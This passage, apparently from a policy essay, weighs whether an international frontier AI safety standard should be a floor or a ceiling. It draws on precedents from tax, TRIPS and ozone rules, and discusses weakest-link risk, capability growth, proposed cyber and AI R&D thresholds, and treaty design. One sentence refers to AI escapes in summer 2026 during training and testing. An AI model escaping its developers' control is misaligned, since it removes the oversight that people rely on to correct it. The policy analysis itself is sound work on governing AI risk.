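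The global minimum tax now applies less widely because the United States, which had asked for the highest rate in 2021, was powerful enough to secure an exemption. The Trump administration rejected the agreement in January 2025. That June, the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum tax. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

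### Patents and copyright

Minimum standards for intellectual property have risen more steadily than most. In 1995 a WTO treaty, TRIPS, set minimum terms for patents and copyright in nearly all trading countries. A patent must last at least 20 years from application, and copyright in a book at least 50 years after its author's death. Members may grant more protection. Rajec, in *The Harmonization Myth in International Intellectual Property Law*, calls TRIPS a set of "floors but not ceilings".

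Supporters of the minimum standards argued that differences between national laws were a barrier to trade. A firm might hesitate to build a factory in a country where its patent would expire five years earlier than elsewhere. Developing countries accepted the minimums in return for better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and other goods.

Rajec shows that rich countries did not keep to the common level they had won, which suggests that uniform rules were not their real aim. While governments were still negotiating TRIPS, the EU was already preparing to add 20 years to its copyright terms. American authors would receive the extra years in Europe only if the United States granted them too, which Congress did in 1998. If an author died in 2000, the TRIPS minimum protects the work until the end of 2050, while European and American law protect it until the end of 2070.

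The United States then wrote the longer term into trade deals with individual countries and regions, including Australia and South Korea. It also asked for patent extensions when officials had been slow to approve an application or a drug. These deals raised the minimum for one country after another without reopening TRIPS, where developing countries could have refused. Under TRIPS, a member that gives stronger rights to one country's citizens must generally give them to the citizens of all other members, so each deal also benefited people from countries that hadn't signed it.

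A later trade deal suggests how much of this depended on American pressure. Twelve countries around the Pacific signed it in 2016, and it required copyright to last 70 years after the author's death. When the United States withdrew the next year, the other eleven suspended that requirement and several others on patents. The pressure still had lasting effects, because some of them had already extended their copyright terms or did so soon afterwards.

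International minimums for copyright and patent protection differ from those for pollution because the industries they affect want them to be higher. A film studio or drug company can earn large sums from a few more years of protection and will pay lobbyists to get them. The cost is spread over millions of readers and patients, few of whom will notice why prices are higher. With pollution limits, the cost falls on the industry and the benefits are spread across the public, so the best-organised group usually wants the minimum to stay low. Ozone rules tightened quickly once the largest producer of CFCs expected to profit from substitutes, and this is the closest an environmental minimum has come to having the kind of industry support that copyright has.

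A rising minimum does not always benefit the public. TRIPS protects patent and copyright owners, and beyond some point stronger rights raise prices without encouraging much more invention or writing. Rajec finds no strong evidence that the present terms are right and argues for letting countries try different rules. TRIPS prevents them from trying shorter terms, and each trade deal that adds years limits their options further.

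## Should a frontier AI safety standard be a minimum or a maximum?

No worldwide agreement yet sets a binding level of safety for frontier models, so governments can still decide whether a future agreement should let its members set stricter rules. This choice affects governments more than companies. Under a maximum, for example, France could not require longer tests than the treaty does, but a developer could still choose to run them.

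### The case for a single level

Few people argue openly for an international ceiling on AI safety rules. The sponsors of American bills that would displace stricter state laws come closest. Many others want harmonisation without saying whether governments could exceed the common level. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) asks for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability, and for safeguards that governments strengthen as models improve. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), on large networks of interacting AI agents, argues that common standards would leave no safe havens for dangerous agents and let other agents work more freely across borders.

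A single rule helps most when duties conflict. Suppose one country orders developers to keep every conversation for five years so that investigators can trace an attack, and another orders them to delete conversations after 30 days to protect privacy. No developer can obey both orders for the same conversation, and a minimum would not resolve the conflict. But most differences between safety rules are in strictness, and a company can comply with rules that differ in this way by meeting the strictest one.

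Uniform tests would also make models easier to compare. If ten governments each test a new model in their own way, the developer has to support ten sets of tests, and nobody can easily combine the results. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore's Tan Kiat How believes countries with different regulatory approaches can still agree on evaluation and incident reporting. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements. But a treaty could make the tests and report forms identical everywhere and still let each government decide what results to require, so the benefits of uniform tests don't justify a ceiling on protection.

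The political argument for a maximum is stronger. Ireland joined the global minimum tax only after negotiators removed the words "at least" from the proposed rate, and an American or Chinese government might similarly accept a testing rule if it knew that Europe could not add to it. But the other countries could give up their freedom to set stricter rules and get nothing in return. The United States obtained looser duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention and then did not ratify it.

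### The case for letting governments go further

Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on much more capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that where best practice is not well established, rules should encourage innovation in safety. It examines one way to do this, requiring developers to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The argument for innovation is mainly an objection to prescribing methods. A maximum that fixed only the acceptable level of risk would still let developers find their own ways of meeting it.

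A maximum would also stop governments from trying stricter rules and showing others the results, as the EU's fully harmonised consumer laws do. Britain, for example, could not require outside testing during training to see whether it catches flaws that pre-release tests miss.

People also cite cross-border harm as a reason for a minimum, but such harm limits what most countries gain from being free to set stricter rules. Norway cannot protect its power grid from a foreign model by regulating Norwegian developers. That freedom matters most to the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and to markets that developers will not give up. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international rules need to cover only five to ten companies. With so few, one strict market could raise the level for everyone, as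 the United States did with double hulls on oil tankers, and a ceiling would rule this out. But a foreign market can only refuse a finished model. It has little control over training and testing elsewhere, the stages at which the escapes of summer 2026 happened.

### Does safety depend on the weakest developer?

In a 1983 article, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round island on which each citizen owns a slice of land and builds a sea wall along its edge. The lowest wall decides whether the island floods, so raising any other wall adds no protection. Frontier AI resembles this "weakest-link" case if one careless developer can cause worldwide harm.

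Suppose four developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of one another, and a fifth has a 10 percent chance.

| Situation | Risk from each careful developer | Risk from the careless one | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 10% | 13.5% |
| The careful four become ten times safer | 0.1% | 10% | 10.4% |
| The careless one matches the others | 1% | 1% | 4.9% |

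Bringing the worst developer up to the others' level does far more good than a tenfold improvement by the best four. The problem remains even if every developer means well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the "unilateralist's curse" to AI companies. The more developers decide separately whether something is safe, the more likely it is that one makes a harmful mistake. If ten well-meaning developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40 percent.

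This reasoning gives some support to a maximum. If effort above the floor adds little, strict governments should be willing to give up their right to exceed it in return for a higher floor or for getting one more reluctant government to join.

However, a careless developer with a weak model may not be able to do much damage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms. In its model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, so a firm far behind the leader adds no risk of its own. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes another model, developed by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the outcome depends on the safety of whichever firm wins the race.

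A floor can still help in such a race, because it can let the leader be safer without losing. In Armstrong's model, each firm chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A firm's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest firm wins. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival 1.0, each knows the other's capability, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. With no floor, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, its speed would be 0.8, and the rival could win with a safety level of 0.1. The leader therefore chooses only 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

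A legal minimum of 0.4 would lower the rival's top speed to 0.6. The leader, already above the minimum, could then raise its own safety level to 0.9 and still stay ahead, which would cut the chance of disaster to 10 percent. But if the leader's capability were 2.5, it could stay ahead at full safety without the minimum, so the minimum would change nothing.

Some safety work is what Hirshleifer called a "best-shot" case, in which the single best effort protects everyone. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in models and publishes it, the others can use it too. A government that pushes its own developers well beyond the common standard may therefore help everyone, and a maximum would prevent it from doing so.

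### A hundredfold in two years

A fixed standard for frontier AI would age unusually fast. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses a "time horizon": the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues:

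growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Time since negotiators fixed the text | Doublings | Growth | Horizon, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times | About 270 hours |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times | About 2,700 hours |
| 4 years | 13.3 | 10,000 times | About 280,000 hours |

The 27-hour figure is METR's highest for a public model. If the trend held through a two-year negotiation, models would be doing tasks that take a person more than a year of full-time work. The last row, equal to about 140 years of work, mostly shows why the trend shouldn't be extrapolated that far. Even so, the ozone treaty's four-year interval between expert reviews would be much too long for a frontier AI standard.

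The estimate is fairly robust to how METR timed its human testers. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent error in either direction would put two-year growth between about 67 and 170 times. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at this pace that would shift the date a model crosses a threshold by only about four months.

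It is less clear whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tasks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly. A longer horizon also does not make a model proportionally more dangerous. Even so, a doubling time of seven months would lengthen the horizon elevenfold in two years.

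An outdated trigger for safeguards covers too many models, which is safer than an outdated test or safeguard that protects too little. Suppose a treaty requires extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 100 hours. By the time it takes effect, it may cover every frontier model and many ordinary ones, which would be burdensome but fairly safe. If the treaty instead required developers to test their models on 100-hour tasks, every new model would pass by then, and the test would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones.

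Thresholds based on computing power, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as a proxy for capability, have a similar problem. Belfield expects these thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only a few systems, but if training becomes more efficient, higher thresholds could exempt dangerous models.

Standards become outdated, which is a strong argument against a maximum, because no government could add missing requirements while the others negotiate. Whether a treaty sets a minimum or a maximum, it should put its duties in the main text and its numbers and tests in an annex that members can change quickly. Annual reviews would still allow tenfold growth between reviews, and to keep growth below fourfold, members would have to finish a review about every seven months.

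### *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to write common thresholds. They compare the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and try to turn the differently worded triggers for extra safeguards into minimum standards that outsiders can check. They use "harmonisation" to mean a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, which leaves companies free to be stricter.

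For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they estimate the harm a model would add, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. This doesn't work for AI that speeds up AI research, because such research could lead to many kinds of harm. For that risk, they look for the "minimum common denominator" of the three companies' triggers.

Anthropic's trigger is two years of normal progress in one year, if AI is plausibly responsible. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", which Anterola and colleagues take to mean three. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating". Measured in months of extra progress, the first two are equal:

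Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

They choose OpenAI's version because it is the least demanding, since a company needs more advanced AI to reach it. Using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, they then apply it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Mythos scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. For the normal rate, they use two older Anthropic models that scored 122 and 138 and came out 357 days apart.

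recent progress = (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

normal progress = (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year

Progress was thus about 2.7 times as fast as normal, well short of five times, and Mythos did not cross the threshold.

This floor is a lowest common denominator by design, and despite the equal totals, it can miss a large, sustained speed-up. A company progressing at four times its normal rate for two years would gain six extra years of progress and never cross it. Anthropic's own trigger would catch that company in the first year if AI was the cause. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up due to AI. Anthropic may therefore already be near its own trigger while still far below the proposed common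 one.

Outsiders would find this hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anterola and colleagues also admit that their threshold measures only progress made before the new model could help with research. It cannot show that AI caused the speed-up, and a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold.

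The cyber floor proposed by Anterola and colleagues is a better argument for common rules. A model would cross it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least once within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold, and the company added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had none, so Mythos Preview triggered no formal response even though it was the more capable attacker. But both models had crossed the proposed floor in April, three months before the paper came out. The paper also suggests higher levels, with less precise triggers.

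One team found too little evidence to set a floor for biological weapons. Anthropic's own trials come closest to testing every step from planning an attack to carrying it out, but they are not standardised and outsiders cannot repeat them. There have also been almost no modern biological attacks to check an estimate against. The team's cyber estimates depend heavily on its own assumptions and ignore the help that AI gives defenders. No authority can enforce a floor across companies. California, for example, can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for missing a shared threshold.

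### When companies watch each other

Anterola and colleagues point out that developers, in their own frameworks, treat safety as partly dependent on competitors. Anthropic calls it "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind expects its safeguards to protect society only if other developers offer similar protection. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

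Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's score 8 when a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 3. The clause could let OpenAI drop to 4, just above the rival. If the law required at least 6 from everyone, the rival would have to rise to 6 and OpenAI could drop no lower than 7. A minimum would therefore help maintain safeguards at companies already above it. These clauses also make developers more plausible parties to an agreement, because the developers acknowledge in them that they would find it easier to do more if others did too.

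Some developers now ask for shared limits. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show at each stage that their safeguards were adequate, but the proposal does not specify the exact threshold, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes. A cap on capability is a minimum standard of protection if governments may set a lower cap, much as a city may set a lower speed limit.

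Companies have trouble agreeing on a minimum by themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that competition authorities may treat a joint pause as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and that fear of an investigation can deter even lawful cooperation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), hidden capabilities also make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. A government can impose a minimum without a deal between competitors, and it can demand information that they would not give each other.

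### Writing a floor that can rise

The best design is probably a minimum level of protection with uniform tests and reporting forms. A savings clause would state explicitly that members may exceed the minimum. The drawback is that developers could never be sure of facing only one set of duties, which may put off the governments that most want certainty. Negotiators could reduce this problem by requiring members to accept one another's test results, while letting each member decide what result is good enough. The savings clause would also need to cover trade law, which the one in the tobacco convention did not.

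Fixed review dates prevent members from forgetting an outdated limit. But frequent reviews give lobbyists regular chances to weaken the rules, and they require experts whom many governments don't have. Developers would also struggle to plan if requirements changed during a training run. A treaty could tighten limits automatically unless members vote to stop it, and could apply new limits only to training runs that begin after the change.

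Members also need a way to act on a review without unanimity. The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure and the tacit acceptance used for shipping rules both provide one, but a government may be bound by a rule it voted against or have to leave the treaty. The United States and China are unlikely to accept that for a technology they consider vital to their security. Majorities can also weaken standards, so a treaty might require a larger majority to lower a standard than to raise it. That would protect the minimum but make mistaken rules harder to remove.

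Tying market access to compliance gives companies and governments a reason to join. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified frontier AI regulation should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. This is plausible because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the chip supply chain, whereas goods controlled for nuclear purposes have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. But the plan depends on the few governments that control the supply, above all the United States, which currently rejects global governance of AI. It could also push excluded countries to build their own chips, and it would be less effective if developers learned to train dangerous models with far less computing power.
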